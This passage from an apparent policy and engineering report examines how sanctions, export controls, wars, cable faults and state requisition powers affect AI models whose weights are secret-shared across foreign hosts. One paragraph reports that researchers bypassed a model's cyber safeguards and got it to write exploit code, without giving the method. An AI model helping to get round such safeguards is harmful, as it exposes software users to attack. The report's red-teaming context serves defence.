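Sanctions can also disrupt secret-shared inference by cutting the link between two hosts, even while both remain connected to everyone else, because the hosts must exchange messages in every layer of the model. A company barred from supplying services to a listed party is probably also barred from running a model jointly with it.

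Suppose five hosts, A to E, use a privacy threshold of t = 1, so that plain inference needs three hosts that can all exchange messages. A's government bans dealings with B, and C's government bans dealings with D. The only groups of three that can still work together consist of E, one of A and B, and one of C and D. All five servers are still running, but the service would now stop if E were lost. Relaying messages through another host is a poor remedy because sanctions usually prohibit indirect supply too.

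### Suppliers that stop early

Companies often withdraw services before the law requires it, a practice known as over-compliance. OFAC can fine a company that broke US sanctions by mistake, and a large supplier earns little from any one customer. Closing an account may cost less than finding out whether keeping it is lawful. A supplier's withdrawal has the same effect as a government order on a host that rents its server or depends on the supplier for logins and software. In three recent cases, European and Indian organisations lost services after a foreign government imposed sanctions, though only some of the withdrawals were clearly voluntary.

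Amsterdam Trade Bank was a Dutch subsidiary of Russia's Alfa-Bank. Britain froze Alfa-Bank's assets in March 2022, and the United States sanctioned both banks on 6 April. The EU had not frozen the Dutch bank's assets, and the bank was not short of money, but other banks and technology suppliers stopped serving it. Dutch newspapers reported that it lost its Microsoft e-mail. An Amsterdam court declared it bankrupt on 22 April, and it never reopened. The US Treasury did not issue a licence for winding down business with the bank until May. American suppliers had to stop serving the bank unless they had a licence, while European suppliers outside US and British jurisdiction chose for themselves whether to stop.

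In February 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's e-mail address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. But Microsoft said that it had at no point stopped or suspended its services to the court. It confirmed that the sanctioned official had lost access, and said that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process. These statements leave open whether Microsoft or the court made the final decision, and neither says when his account was restored. Either way, only Khan's account was affected, and the rest of the court stayed online. Even so, the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported in October 2025 that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package.

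The EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner 49 per cent owned by Russia's Rosneft, on 18 July 2025. According to Reuters, Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara on 22 July, which cut off employees' e-mail and Teams messaging. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court and said that Microsoft was also withholding Nayara's own data. Lawyers told the court on 30 July that Microsoft had restored the services, so the interruption lasted about eight days. Neither India nor the United States had sanctioned Nayara, and the refiner blamed Microsoft's unilateral reading of EU law. But Microsoft's EU subsidiaries must obey EU sanctions, so some of the suspension may have been compulsory.

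If a host had been in Nayara's position, its share would have been intact on the supplier's disks but inaccessible for eight days. A group of five hosts with t = 1 could have kept running without it, because three hosts are enough, but with t = 2 the service would have stopped, because plain inference needs all five. If one supplier rented servers to three of the five hosts and cut them all off, the service would stop under either threshold.

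### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government used export controls against an AI model that was already in use. Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, had released two versions of one underlying model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few partners for defensive work.

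Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The letter, quoted in a Bloomberg report reprinted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic to have a licence, until further notice, to export, re-export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations. The order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees because it covered "deemed exports". Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is a deemed export to that person's country.

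The order did not bar Americans from using the models, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). So Anthropic switched both models off for every customer that evening and left its other models running. The law firm Greenberg Traurig pointed out in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that checking logins would not have been enough, because many customers had built the models into their own software, which passed on requests from staff and contractors of any nationality.

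| Date (2026) | Step | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases the models | Open to general users | Open to selected partners |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence | Off for all customers | Off for all customers |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts listed organisations | Still off | Approved for the listed organisations |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls | No licence needed | No licence needed |
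| 1 July | Anthropic restores access | Back after 19 days | Access restored |

#### The legal grounds

The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter that covered every foreigner in the world. Such a letter privately tells one company that it needs a licence for particular transactions. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has used these letters fairly regularly for chips and chip-making equipment going to China, but those letters concerned specific counterparties.

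Commerce relied on two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which implement that Act, lets Commerce require a licence when the risk of an item reaching military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia is unacceptable. Mayer Brown grants that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the second ground a factual basis, but it knows of no precedent for using a rule about particular countries to require a licence worldwide.

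Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger. According to Anthropic, the trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit the flaw. Anthropic repeated the tests and found that weaker models, including some from other companies, could do the same. The administration said the company had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Other observers suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had already declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over contract terms, according to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026).

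#### Exemption, withdrawal and lawsuit

A second letter, dated 26 June, lifted the licence requirement only for Mythos 5. The exemption covered organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the technique from the Amazon report in over 99 per cent of cases. Lutnick said Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

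No court decided whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a US company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued in the federal court in Washington on 23 June. According to The Next Web (2026), it asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the complaint accused the government of going beyond the Export Control Reform Act. Legion dropped the case once access returned. One of its lawyers said that every company building on American AI still faced the same threat, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Commerce could therefore send a similar letter again, and neither Anthropic nor its customers would have a ruling to rely on.

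### What the same order would do to a split model

Fable 5 was also available through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Anthropic had to restore access there too. A single letter to the owner had stopped the service at all of them. Commerce did not need to order the cloud companies to stop, although it could have done so because they are American.

An American owner with five hosts in five foreign states would be in the same position. To comply with such an order, it would have to close its users' accounts, tell every host to stop, and end any supply of random material for the computation. All five hosts would stop together, so the tolerance for losses worked out above would not help, whatever the threshold and however friendly the host states.

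Foreign hosts could in theory disobey an order to stop. Three of the five together have enough shares to run the model, and if they can make their own random material, they do not need the owner's help. A host state with a blocking law might order its host to continue. But the owner would risk penalties for having given foreigners a model it could not recall, and the disobedient hosts would risk sanctions. An owner that wants to be able to obey its own government has to build in a way to stop the hosts, which the home state can then order it to use.

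The exemption of 26 June suggests how a government might license a split model host by host. With seven hosts and t = 2, plain inference needs five of them. If the annex named only four, the service would stay off even though most of its hosts had permission to run.

Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers responded to the nineteen days by calling the American power a "kill switch". Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, argue that the order showed a theoretical dependency to be real, because companies and public bodies in allied countries lost the models without notice and had no claim under their contracts. Their recommendations for smaller states include negotiated guarantees of access and control over inference at home. Hosting one share gives a state much less than that. The state can interrupt the service if the quorum is tight, but it cannot keep the service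 running after the owner's home state has ordered the owner to stop.

### Whether sending one share abroad exports the model

The June order applied to a model already in use. An owner that wants to split its weights among foreign hosts first has to determine whether it needs a licence to send them the shares. The answer depends on several premises, and Commerce has not published a ruling on secret shares.

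#### Something crosses the border

Section 734.13 of the EAR defines an export as an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States, in any manner. An American owner who uploads a share to a server in Switzerland sends a file out of the country, but that alone does not require a licence. Most goods and software can go to most countries without one, unless Commerce has put the item on its control list or has restricted the destination, the recipient or the use.

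#### Weights are not currently under an enforced control of their own

In January 2025 the Biden administration added model weights to the control list as part of its "AI diffusion" rule. The entry covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. In June 2026 Mayer Brown still described the rule as subject to a policy of non-enforcement. The licence requirement in the letter to Anthropic lasted eighteen days.

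An owner can currently probably send a share to a host in a friendly country without a licence, whether or not the share counts as the model. Sending one to an embargoed country or a restricted recipient is still prohibited. Whether a share counts as the model would matter again if Commerce enforced the 2025 rule, issued a new one or sent another letter.

#### A share may or may not count as the controlled technology

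The Export Control Reform Act defines technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item. Under section 734.15 of the EAR, technology is released when a foreign person inspects an item and the inspection reveals the technology, or when someone passes it on orally or in writing. The owner's best argument is that nobody can learn a weight by inspecting a single share. In the earlier example, the first host's share of the weight 7 was the number 10, which is compatible with every possible weight.

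A government lawyer would argue that the share is necessary for use even though it reveals nothing. The owner made it from the weights and sent it abroad so that a foreign server could help run the model, and the file has no other use. The EAR also forbid transactions intended to evade the licensing rules, and a company that exported a controlled model in five individually meaningless pieces would risk being accused of evasion.

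The owner's argument that no licence is needed holds only while t or fewer shares are abroad. Once t + 1 are outside the United States, the foreign hosts can reconstruct the weights together, and the owner will find it hard to deny that the model has left the country. With five hosts and t = 2, the owner could send two shares abroad but would have to keep the other three at home. Those three are enough to recover the weights, so a US court could obtain the whole model from hosts on its own territory. Plain inference would still need all five hosts, so either foreign state could stop the service. This arrangement strengthens the owner's argument but gives up most of the benefit of spreading the shares.

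With additive sharing, the owner needs to keep only one piece at home and can send the rest abroad, but any one of the host states can then halt inference.

#### The exclusion for encrypted data fits storage better than inference

Under section 734.18 of the EAR, sending, taking or storing technology or software is not an export if four conditions hold. The data must be unclassified. It must have end-to-end encryption, meaning that it stays encrypted from the sender to the intended recipient and no third party receives the means to decrypt it. The encryption must meet the US government's FIPS 140-2 standard or its successors, or be equally effective. Finally, nobody may intentionally store the data in Russia or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

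An owner that encrypts its weights, stores the file in Switzerland and keeps the key at home fits these conditions well. Secret sharing fits them less well because it has no separate key, though it might count as an equally effective method, since it protects the weights at least as well as encryption does. Under a 2-of-3 scheme, any host could recover the weights with one other host's share. Commerce could therefore argue that the owner has given third parties the means of decryption, and the owner could reply that no single third party has received enough to recover the weights.

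The exclusion also covers only sending, taking and storing. Hosts that run the model compute with their shares as well, even though the weights never appear in readable form. A backup share in a foreign data centre is therefore more likely to qualify for the exclusion than the same share in active use.

Splitting a decryption key instead of the weights raises a different issue, because the EAR treat keys and passwords as "access information". Under section 734.19, an exporter that sends such information abroad, knowing that this will result in the technology's unauthorised release, needs the same authorisation as for the technology itself. One key share releases nothing by itself, but enough shares must be combined on a foreign machine for it to load the model, and the owner knows this when it sends them.

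#### The claim that remote access is itself a release

For years the Commerce Department held that a foreigner who uses software over the internet does not receive an export, as long as no technology or source code is transferred. It said so in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June 2026. Mayer Brown says companies have relied on them widely. The letter to Anthropic, however, treated access to a model through an API as a controlled release.

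For a split model, this disagreement matters more than the status of a share. If the older opinions are right, foreign customers can send questions freely, and the owner has to worry only about where the shares go. If the letter was right, the owner may need a licence for each foreign customer, even when every share is in the United States. The hosts could do little to enforce such a rule, since they see only shares of a question. The owner would have to check customers' nationality before their devices split the question, a check that Anthropic could not carry out in June.

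A bill in Congress suggests that many legislators thought Commerce lacked this power. The Remote Access Security Act would amend the 2018 Act so that Commerce could regulate remote access as well as exports. It passed the House by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), which describes it as a response to Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in data centres abroad. On 12 June, Commerce required a licence for access to a model. On 25 June, FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, wrote that the department's export-control bureau had no authority to require a licence for access to chips through the cloud.

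The bill has not become law. The Senate version, *S. 3519* (2025), went to the Banking Committee in December 2025, and the House bill later went to the same committee. PolicySoup's tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*, still showed the House bill there in early August 2026. In June, the House bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, also proposed adding its text to another bill, in an *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* published by the House Rules Committee.

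The amendment defines remote access as access to an item under US export jurisdiction "by a foreign person through a network connection", including even negligent access. Baker McKenzie explains that under the House bill, Commerce could apply its controls only after determining that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. If the model counts as such an item, the definition would probably cover a foreign customer's questions. It is less clear that the definition would cover a foreign host, which works on its own share and on masked numbers from the other hosts and never has access to the weights.

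An owner would be sensible to ask the Commerce Department for an advisory opinion before sending the first share abroad, but the June letter contradicted three such opinions while they were still on the department's website.

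## Severed connections and damaged data centres

A drone strike, a power failure or a broken cable can take a server offline without any government order and without giving anyone its share of the weights. The other hosts must then operate without that server for a period that depends largely on whether it has burned down, lost power or only lost its connection.

### What happens to a query and to the stored share

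Each host keeps its share of the weights on disk. While it works on a query, it also keeps its shares of the intermediate results in memory.

A fire that destroys the server destroys both the host's share of the weights and its part of the query. The host can return only with new hardware and a new share, which the others can help rebuild. A power failure erases the memory but normally leaves the disk intact, so after a restart the host still has its share of the weights but has lost its part of the query. Before it rejoins, it must learn from the others which stored Beaver triples the group has already used, since each can be used for only one multiplication.

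A server that is cut off but still running loses no data. If the connection returns within seconds, the hosts can resume the query at the layer where they stopped. After several weeks, the other hosts may have moved to a newer model or replaced their shares, in which case the returning host's share will no longer work with theirs.

If enough hosts remain, they can finish the interrupted query. They may have to repeat the current layer, because the missing host's last message may have reached only some of them. If too few remain, the query stalls, and the user may have to send it again.

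### The March 2026 strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, divides each of its regions into at least three availability zones. Each zone consists of one or more data centres with their own power, cooling and network connections, so the region can keep working if one zone fails.

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones struck two AWS facilities in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and damaged a third in Bahrain by exploding nearby. The Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, called this the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* (2026). The strikes damaged buildings and power supplies, and the water used to fight the fires caused further damage. 404 Media's *Amazon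 Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* (2026) reports that the fire department shut off the mains power and the generators at one UAE site, and that AWS then had to wait for permission to turn them back on.

The Stack reported on 2 March that one zone in AWS's UAE region was on fire after a hit, another had lost power and the third had connection problems. Later that day AWS described two of the zones as significantly impaired. The third was working normally, although some of its services were affected because they depended on the other two. w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war* (2026) counted at least 25 disrupted services and 34 degraded ones, including rented servers, file storage and databases. Several large UAE banks, two payment companies and Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery platform, reported disruptions.

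AWS repeatedly lengthened its estimate of the recovery time. It first expected to reconnect the burning zone within several hours, then expected recovery to take at least a day. On 30 April it expected recovery to take several months, and its status page still listed 37 UAE services as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). On 15 September it announced that it could not restore data held only in the zone that had caught fire, and it was still working on the other two zones.

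Bahrain eventually did worse, although the March strike had affected only one zone there. Drone activity disrupted the region again on 23 March. Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026) notes that AWS did not confirm whether the drones had damaged its buildings. In April a second zone failed and the whole region went offline. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reported Iran's claim in July that it had destroyed the site with cruise missiles. By then the site had been out of service for about three months. In September AWS said it had exhausted every option for recovering data that customers had not moved, according to Reuters' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* (2026). AWS promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

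Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that most customers had moved to other regions before the data losses became permanent, some of them by restoring backups. The host of a share could also keep a backup abroad, but this gives governments another copy to capture. If host A stores its backup in host B's state, that state's government can take two different shares on its own territory, which is enough to restore the weights when the privacy threshold is t = 1.

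### Why the spare zones did not help

AWS had designed its regions to survive the failure of one availability zone (AZ). This protects against fires, floods and faulty transformers, which seldom affect two zones on the same day, but an enemy can choose to hit two at once. The zones of an AWS region are all within 100 kilometres of each other, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). Their fences, guards and cameras keep out intruders but cannot stop a missile. In September AWS said that the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand".

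MongoDB, a database company, typically keeps three copies of a customer's data on separate servers, and the database accepts new entries only while a majority of the copies (a quorum) can communicate. A database with one copy in each UAE zone would have lost its quorum when two zones failed. On 1 April MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) urged customers to move their databases to other regions at once instead of waiting for the zones to recover.

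Data-residency rules often require government agencies, banks and healthcare providers to keep their data in the country. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, points out that AWS customers bound by such rules had to endure the outage because they could not legally move to a working region abroad. Customers of a split model would face these rules from the first day, because their queries go abroad in shares. A bank that is allowed to use such a service could probably accept a substitute host in another state.

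Suppose an owner had put one share of the weights on a server in each of the three UAE zones, with any two shares enough to restore them. This arrangement could survive the loss of any one site, but the strikes would have left only one share on a working server. Another would have been permanently lost, and the third would have been out of reach or unreliable for months.

The UAE is considering spreading the sites of its planned 5-gigawatt AI campus more widely within the country, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). This would limit the damage from a single strike, but all the sites would still be within range of the same drones, and one government could still order all of them to stop. An owner should therefore not count several sites in one state as independent hosts.

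The number of states can also overstate how widely the risk is spread. If the three hosts had been in the UAE, Bahrain and Switzerland, the same war could have disabled two of them by April. The choice of company affects the risk too. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked the Bahrain site because AWS served the US military, and in late March they published a list of 18 companies as potential targets. If hosts in several Gulf states all rent from a company on that list, they could become targets together.

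### A cable fault and an internet shutdown

Cable faults cut off working servers more often than wars do. Around 00:00 on 2 January 2026, a fault on the West Africa Cable System (WACS), which runs from South Africa to Portugal and Britain, disrupted the Republic of Congo's internet connections. Traffic from the country fell 82 per cent below the expected level and recovered after about 63 hours, according to Cloudflare's *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (2026). Cloudflare can detect drops in a country's traffic because it carries web traffic for many sites.

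The same cable failed again on 29 October, on the segment between the two Congos. Congo Telecom reported no disruption for its customers because its equipment automatically switched traffic to backup links, according to Nigerian Tribune's *WACS Submarine Cable repairs enter critical phase* (2026). The cable returned to service 18 days later, on 16 November, according to Telecompaper's *WACS subsea cable completes repairs* (2026). The fault apparently did not disrupt customers' service, so a host's exposure depends more on its alternative routes than on how often a cable breaks. However, the backup links need enough capacity for secret-shared inference, which may exchange hundreds of gigabytes to produce a short answer.

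A government-ordered shutdown can last much longer. Iran cut off most of its population on 28 February 2026, as military strikes on the country escalated, and traffic fell to well under 1 per cent of its previous level. Ohlsen's *Natural disasters and government interference* (2026) puts the shutdown at 88 days. By 27 May, traffic had returned to 40 per cent of its earlier volume.

Iran's networks remained visible to the rest of the internet throughout, which suggests that the authorities filtered traffic instead of disconnecting the networks. Reports described lists of approved sites and special SIM cards for approved users. A host state could therefore cut off its population and leave a data centre connected, or do the reverse. The national figures do not show what would happen to a data centre with a private international line, but the line would still need the government's permission.

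### Five hosts split three against two

A network partition is a failure that divides a group of computers into parts that cannot communicate with each other. Suppose a model has five hosts, A to E, and a cable fault separates A, B and C from D and E. All five servers are undamaged, and the hosts within each part can still exchange messages. Whether inference continues depends on the privacy threshold t and on whether the hosts have a stock of triples, which reduces the number of hosts needed.

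| Privacy threshold | Method | Hosts needed | A, B and C | D and E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 1 | Plain protocol | 3 | Continue | Stop |
| t = 2 | Plain protocol | 5 | Stop | Stop |
| t = 2 | Stored triples | 3 | Continue | Stop |
| t = 1 | Stored triples | 2 | Continue | Continue |

With a quorum of three, A, B and C can keep answering users who can reach them, but users who can reach only D and E get no answers. With a quorum of five, a single broken cable stops the service for everyone.

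In the last row, the two sides may use the same triple for different questions, which would leak information about the users' texts. The hosts can avoid this by reserving part of the stock of triples for each side in advance, or by requiring three hosts even when two would be enough. The second option would let at most one side continue, because five hosts cannot form two separate groups of three.

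### Why silence is ambiguous

When D and E stop responding, A, B and C cannot determine whether the cable has broken, the two servers have lost power, or soldiers have taken them away. D and E likewise cannot determine why they have lost contact with the other three. A digital signature can prove that a message came from a particular host, but no cryptographic method can show why a message failed to arrive. If D reconnects with the right signature, somebody may still have copied its disk while it was out of contact.

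Outside observers have the same difficulty at first. Ohlsen compares a power failure in Tanzania in June 2026 with the government's election blackout of October 2025 and finds the traffic data nearly identical. Operators may not explain the cause quickly either. AWS first said that "objects" had struck its UAE data centre and took about 36 hours to say publicly that they were drones. Contacting the missing host's staff by telephone or satellite could shorten the uncertainty, but people under arrest or under orders may not be able to speak freely.

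The hosts have to use a timeout, a fixed period after which they treat a silent member as absent. Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved in 1985 that no deterministic procedure can guarantee that a group of computers reaches agreement if messages can take arbitrarily long and even one computer may crash. Practical systems usually let a majority decide, which may delay a decision but prevents two contradictory ones. Under that rule, A, B and C can exclude D and E, which are too few to exclude anyone.

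#### Short and long timeouts

A short timeout excludes hosts that are slow but still working. Suppose the group runs the plain protocol with t = 1 and a timeout of one second. Congestion delays messages from D and E by two seconds, so the others exclude them. If C then loses power, A and B are too few to continue, and the service stops even though D and E are working.

With a timeout of ten minutes, the hosts would have kept D and E. But if D had really crashed, every query in progress might have waited ten minutes for it, even though the other four could have finished the work. A longer timeout also doesn't help when a connection is slow but never fails. In early October 2026, a subsea fibre break reduced the international bandwidth of Globe Telecom in the Philippines, which expected the repair to take a few weeks, according to Daily Tribune's *Globe taps backup links after cable break*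 (2026). If a token takes 500 message exchanges and a damaged link delays each by one second, the delay adds more than eight minutes per token without triggering a two-second timeout.

The hosts can reduce the conflict by using two time limits. After a second or so, they continue without the silent host, as long as a quorum remains, but let it rejoin when it reappears. They exclude it permanently and start to replace it only after a much longer period. For each layer, they must still agree on which members' messages to use, or their new shares will not be consistent with each other.

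The table compares two possible limits for permanent exclusion with interruptions in 2026 that Cloudflare, Ohlsen and Help Net Security describe. It treats a host as cut off for the whole of each interruption.

| Interruption | Length | Limit of one hour | Limit of three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdowns during exams in Iraq | About 90 minutes each | Needless exclusion | Host stays |
| Shutdowns during exams in Sudan | About 3.5 hours each | Needless exclusion | Host stays |
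| Cable cut near Saint Lucia | About 20 hours | Needless exclusion | Host stays |
| WACS fault in January | About 63 hours | Needless exclusion | Host stays |
| Shutdown in Iran | 88 days | Exclusion | Exclusion |
| Drone strike on the worst-hit UAE zone | Permanent | Exclusion | Exclusion |

A three-day limit would have been better in four of the six cases, and in the other two it would have delayed the replacement by less than three days. Such a limit suits a group that can work without the missing host. If the service needs all five hosts, it is unavailable for the whole three days.

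### What standby hosts and stored triples can bridge

A standby host is a spare server that takes over when another stops. If it already has a share, it can take over within seconds and keep running until something else fails. With t = 2 and a quorum of five, a sixth host lets the service survive one loss. It also gives governments a sixth share to capture, while three shares are still enough to restore the weights. The spare should be out of reach of any war that threatens the other hosts, and it should not depend on the same cable or cloud company as they do.

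An empty standby host holds no share that an adversary could capture, but it has to receive one before it can help. At 8 bytes per number, a Shamir share of a model with 7 billion weights is 56 gigabytes. Sending it takes about 90 seconds at 5 Gbit/s and 75 minutes at 100 Mbit/s. For a model with a trillion weights, the share is 8 terabytes, and sending it takes about three and a half hours on the fast link or more than a week on the slow one. An owner who relies on empty standby hosts therefore needs fast connections that survive the original failure.

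When t = 2, A, B and C can use stored triples to work without D and E until the triples run out. Stored triples cannot make up for the loss of a third host.

The two-server system *FuseFSS* uses 134 gigabytes of random material for 64 tokens, or about 2 gigabytes per token, which allows a rough estimate of how long a stock of this material would last. Three hosts with Shamir shares would need a different amount, but probably also gigabytes per token. Hiding the weights of a model with 7 billion weights would add only about 27 megabytes per token if the hosts masked whole matrices.

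*Comet* averages a minute and a half per token on its fast link. At that speed, the hosts would produce about 2,500 tokens during an interruption as long as the January cable fault. They would need roughly 5 terabytes of material, which fits on one large disk. An interruption as long as Iran's shutdown would take about 180 terabytes, which is expensive but possible. A service producing ten tokens per second would use up 5 terabytes in about four minutes.

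Once the stock of triples is gone, the three remaining hosts can make more only by slower methods that rely on encryption. Their operators should therefore start preparing a substitute host while triples remain, even if the missing host's operator promises a quick return. When an AWS zone in the UAE caught fire, the company expected it to be back within several hours, but six months later it gave up on the data there.

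## The powers of a host state to requisition, seize or confiscate a server

Officials who take over a server on their own territory usually act under a statute. Its terms determine whether the server keeps running, who gives orders to the operator and whether the state has to pay.

### Five forms of taking

Requisition is the compulsory use or taking of property by a state for a public need, normally with compensation. An army might requisition a data centre for its processors, in which case the server there drops out of the group holding the weights. In a seizure, officers take physical possession of property, for example as evidence in a criminal case. The owner keeps legal title and may get the machine back.

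Confiscation permanently transfers title to the state without payment, usually as a punishment or against an enemy. In a nationalisation, the state takes ownership of a company or a whole industry, including its servers. It normally owes compensation, though the parties may argue about the amount for years. Under compelled operation, the operator keeps the building, the machine and the staff but must use them to do the work the state wants.

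| Form | Does the host keep running? | Who controls the server? | Is compensation due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requisition | Only if the state wants the same service | The state, or the operator under its orders | Normally yes |
| Seizure | Usually not | Officers of the state | Usually not, if the seizure was lawful |
| Confiscation | Only if the state chooses | The state, permanently | No |
| Nationalisation | Usually | The state, as owner of the company | Normally yes, often after a dispute |
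| Compelled operation | Yes | The operator, under orders | Normally the ordinary price |

At each site, the operator or its cloud supplier owns the machine, while another company owns the model. Statutory compensation may therefore cover only the hardware, leaving the model's owner to sue for the remaining loss.

The legal form is also a poor guide to whether the state obtains the share of the weights. An army that requisitions graphics processors for its own programs may have no interest in the share, but its technicians have physical access to the disk. A host under compelled operation may be secretly ordered to hand over a copy. An owner should therefore count a share as captured once officials have had unsupervised access to the disk.

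### Two American powers

Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US president require domestic companies to accept federal contracts for materials and services and to fulfil them first, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). He has to find that a contract is necessary or appropriate for national defence, but he does not need a war or a declared emergency. The government pays for what it orders, and the Act protects the company from claims by customers whose work it had to postpone.

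A host in Virginia could thus receive an order to give all its processors to the Pentagon. Nobody would touch its share, but it would stop taking part in inference. With five hosts and a privacy threshold of t = 2, its absence would also stop the plain protocol.

It is less clear whether Title I covers data. The Act defines materials to include technical information that accompanies them, and services to include work needed for defence programmes. A government lawyer could argue that these definitions cover running a model, or even supplying its weights. However, the president can give such an order only to someone able to carry it out, and a host with only one share of a model cannot deliver the whole model.

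The original Act also had a Title II, which allowed the government to requisition property. Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. A year earlier, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court had ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. A president would therefore need another statute to seize a server itself, and not only use its services.

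Title I expires regularly as well. It lapsed in October and November 2025 and was due to end again on 30 September 2026. In early September 2026, Congress extended a list of authorities that included defence production, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026). The extension lasts until 11 December at the latest, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). The Congressional Research Service notes that a pending bill would renew the Act for five years and limit when the president may use Title I.

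The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the basis of most US sanctions. Section 1702(a)(1)(B), in the text published by OFAC, lets the president block property in which a foreign country or its nationals have any interest, though the owner keeps title to the blocked property.

Clause (C), which Congress added in 2001, allows confiscation, but on much narrower grounds. It applies only during armed hostilities that involve the United States, or after another state or a group of foreigners has attacked it. According to the wording reproduced by OpenJurist, the president can then confiscate only the property of foreigners who he determines planned, authorised, aided or took part in the hostilities or attack. Title passes to the agency he names.

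The notes in Lexaris' *50 USC 1702* include an example, Executive Order 13290. President Bush used that order in March 2003, as the invasion of Iraq began, to confiscate about 1.7 billion dollars of Iraqi state money in the United States, but he exempted Iraq's diplomatic property.

Clause (C) therefore poses much less risk to a French or Japanese company with a host in the United States, which has little to fear from it, than to a company from a state at war with the United States. The clause would probably cover the share of the weights as well as the machine, because it applies to "any property" and OFAC's sanctions regulations generally count intangibles such as patents and copyrights as property.

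### Dutch, Chinese and British powers

The Dutch Goods Availability Act of 1952 sets a much lower threshold. The original bill, in the records of the Dutch parliament (Staten-Generaal), let ministers act only in war, danger of war or related exceptional circumstances. By 2025, Article 2 let a minister issue orders he considered necessary to keep goods available in preparation for emergencies, so he could act before one had happened. Members of the lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2025) quoted Article 2 when they asked the minister which emergency he had in mind.

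The Act lets ministers give orders about the condition and location of goods without taking ownership. The bill defined goods as all things, movable or immovable, tangible or intangible, which would include a file. Article 5, as printed in the official gazette, the Staatsblad (1952), requires the state to compensate owners and other holders for damage caused by an order.

Such an order could forbid the operator to delete the host's share, move the disk abroad or replace the share with a new one. The host would keep running and nobody would copy anything, but the owner could no longer withdraw the share if it came to distrust the host state.

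China's National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 allows requisition only after the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress has ordered general or partial mobilisation, which it does when the country's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity or security is under threat. If state reserves are not enough, local governments may then requisition civilian facilities, equipment, premises and other materials, and every organisation must accept this. The authorities must issue a receipt, return the property after use and compensate for damage and direct economic loss.

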